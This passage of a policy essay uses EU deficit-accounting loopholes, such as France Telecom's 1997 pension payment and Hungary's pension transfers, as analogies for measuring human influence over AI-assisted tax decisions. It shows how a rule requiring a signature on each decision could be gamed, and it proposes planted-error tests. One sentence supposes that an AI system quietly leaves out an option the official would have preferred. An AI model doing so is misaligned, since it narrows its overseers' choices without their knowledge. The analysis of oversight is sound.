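In 1997, for example, France needed to keep its deficit within the 3% limit. France Telecom agreed to make a huge one-time payment to the government, which in return took over the company's pension obligations. The government's finances hadn't improved in substance, because it would have to pay those pensions later. The statisticians nevertheless counted the payment as reducing the deficit. It accounted for almost half of that year's reduction and allowed France to meet the limit. Belgium and Portugal later did much the same.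 The EU didn't end this treatment until its revised accounting rules took effect in September 2014.

Formal tests of control also caused problems during the financial crisis. Ireland set up a vehicle to take over bad loans from its banks. Private investors owned 51 per cent of it, but the state guaranteed 95 per cent of the securities it used to pay for the loans, and a state agency could veto its decisions. Eurostat allowed it to stay outside government because of its private owners. A similar German body was publicly owned, so Eurostat counted it as part of government, adding about 1 per cent of GDP to Germany's debt. An advisory committee had recommended looking at who made the decisions and who would pay for any losses, rather than who owned the body. A rule that counted the human seats on a board would have the same weakness as the ownership test.

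Targets can also change policy itself. Poland had started to put part of its workers' pension contributions into private funds to prepare for an ageing population. The government still had to pay current pensions, so it borrowed 1.5 to 2% of GDP a year to cover the gap. The borrowing raised its official debt immediately, but that figure didn't include the reduction in its future pension promises. In 2011 Poland cut the contributions to private funds from 7.3% of wages to 2.3%. Hungary went further and moved private pension assets into the state system, which helped turn a deficit of 4.4% of GDP into a surplus of 4.2% within a year. Ynesta and colleagues expected this to harm Hungary's public finances in the long run. The crisis had also put both governments under pressure, so the deficit rules may not have been the only cause.

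A figure that is easy to count can also displace a better one. Some EU countries hesitated to include unpaid bills in government debt because the amounts were hard to measure precisely. Ynesta and colleagues thought even rough estimates would improve the measure, and described the preference for precision as being "exactly wrong instead of being approximately right". An office that monitored human influence would be similarly tempted to count signatures instead of independent judgements, because signatures are much easier to count.

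Finally, a definition can favour one side's values for a long time. The EU's definition of the deficit doesn't spread the cost of a bridge over its useful life, so a government under pressure to cut its deficit has a reason to postpone bridges. This puts people who think investment deserves more protection at a disadvantage every year. A standard based on signatures would favour people who care most about personal responsibility over those who care more about good results or about who sets the options. Once ministries had bought software and trained staff to meet that standard, they would have a reason to resist changing it.

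### What the office could do before anyone agrees

Supporters of an early standard can reply that standards can be revised. Van de Ven (2022), a co-author of the OECD paper, notes that statisticians regularly update the SNA to reflect changes in the economy. But updates can be slow. The SNA did not count computer software as an asset until its 1993 edition, 25 years after the previous one. AI is changing far too quickly for that schedule. A law could require a review every two years, although frequent changes would make trends harder to follow and give governments more chances to choose rules that make them look good. Publishing the old and new measures together for a time would help with both problems.

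Using several indicators makes gaming harder too. If officials sign refunds in batches, the share of signed decisions stays at 100 per cent but the share of opened files falls. If they then open files without reading them, a test with planted errors might catch them. Ynesta and colleagues similarly recommended that public finance reports publish more indicators alongside the headline figures.

The best argument for starting early is that some evidence will otherwise never exist. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* argues for tracking AI's effects over time because sweeping changes are hard to make sense of while they are happening. Anyone who wants to know in 2036 whether people have lost influence will need figures from the 2020s for comparison.

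This is a reason to start keeping records early, more than to settle a definition early. In 1967 the Commission on Budget Concepts could calculate its new deficit for every year back to 1957, because the government had kept records of its taxes, payments and loans. If the tax office keeps its log, a later standard-setter can apply a new definition to old decisions. But nobody can test later how many planted errors the officials of 2026 would have caught. The office would therefore have to start some tests before people agreed on how to interpret the results. It could publish the results as provisional and attach no targets to them, which would give officials less reason to game them.

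### A rule that a person must sign every decision

Suppose the legislature now requires an official to sign every decision that an AI system recommends. The tax office complies on the first day, because its officials already sign all 10,000 refunds. An official who signs 400 of them in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If that is still too slow, managers can define 500 refunds as one decision, so that one signature covers them all. They might also spend the budget for human review on faster signing software, because only signatures count toward the figure.

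The rule also favors some values over others, because taxpayers who care mainly about correct payments would be better off without the signature if the AI made fewer mistakes on its own. And no one could tell from the signature or the log that the AI had left out an option the official would have preferred.

Still, a signature with a name and a time is useful. A taxpayer who thinks the decision is wrong knows whom to ask, and a critic can calculate the 72 seconds. After two years, legislators could use these records to revise the rule, dropping it for simple refunds and requiring officials to record their own view first in serious cases.

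The replies therefore support using signatures as a record, but not as a measure of influence. The office could require signatures but publish the time officials spend on each file. At 72 seconds each, the 10,000 refunds take 200 hours. At ten minutes each, they take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time official's working year. Legislators who wanted somebody to read the files would have to pay for that time.
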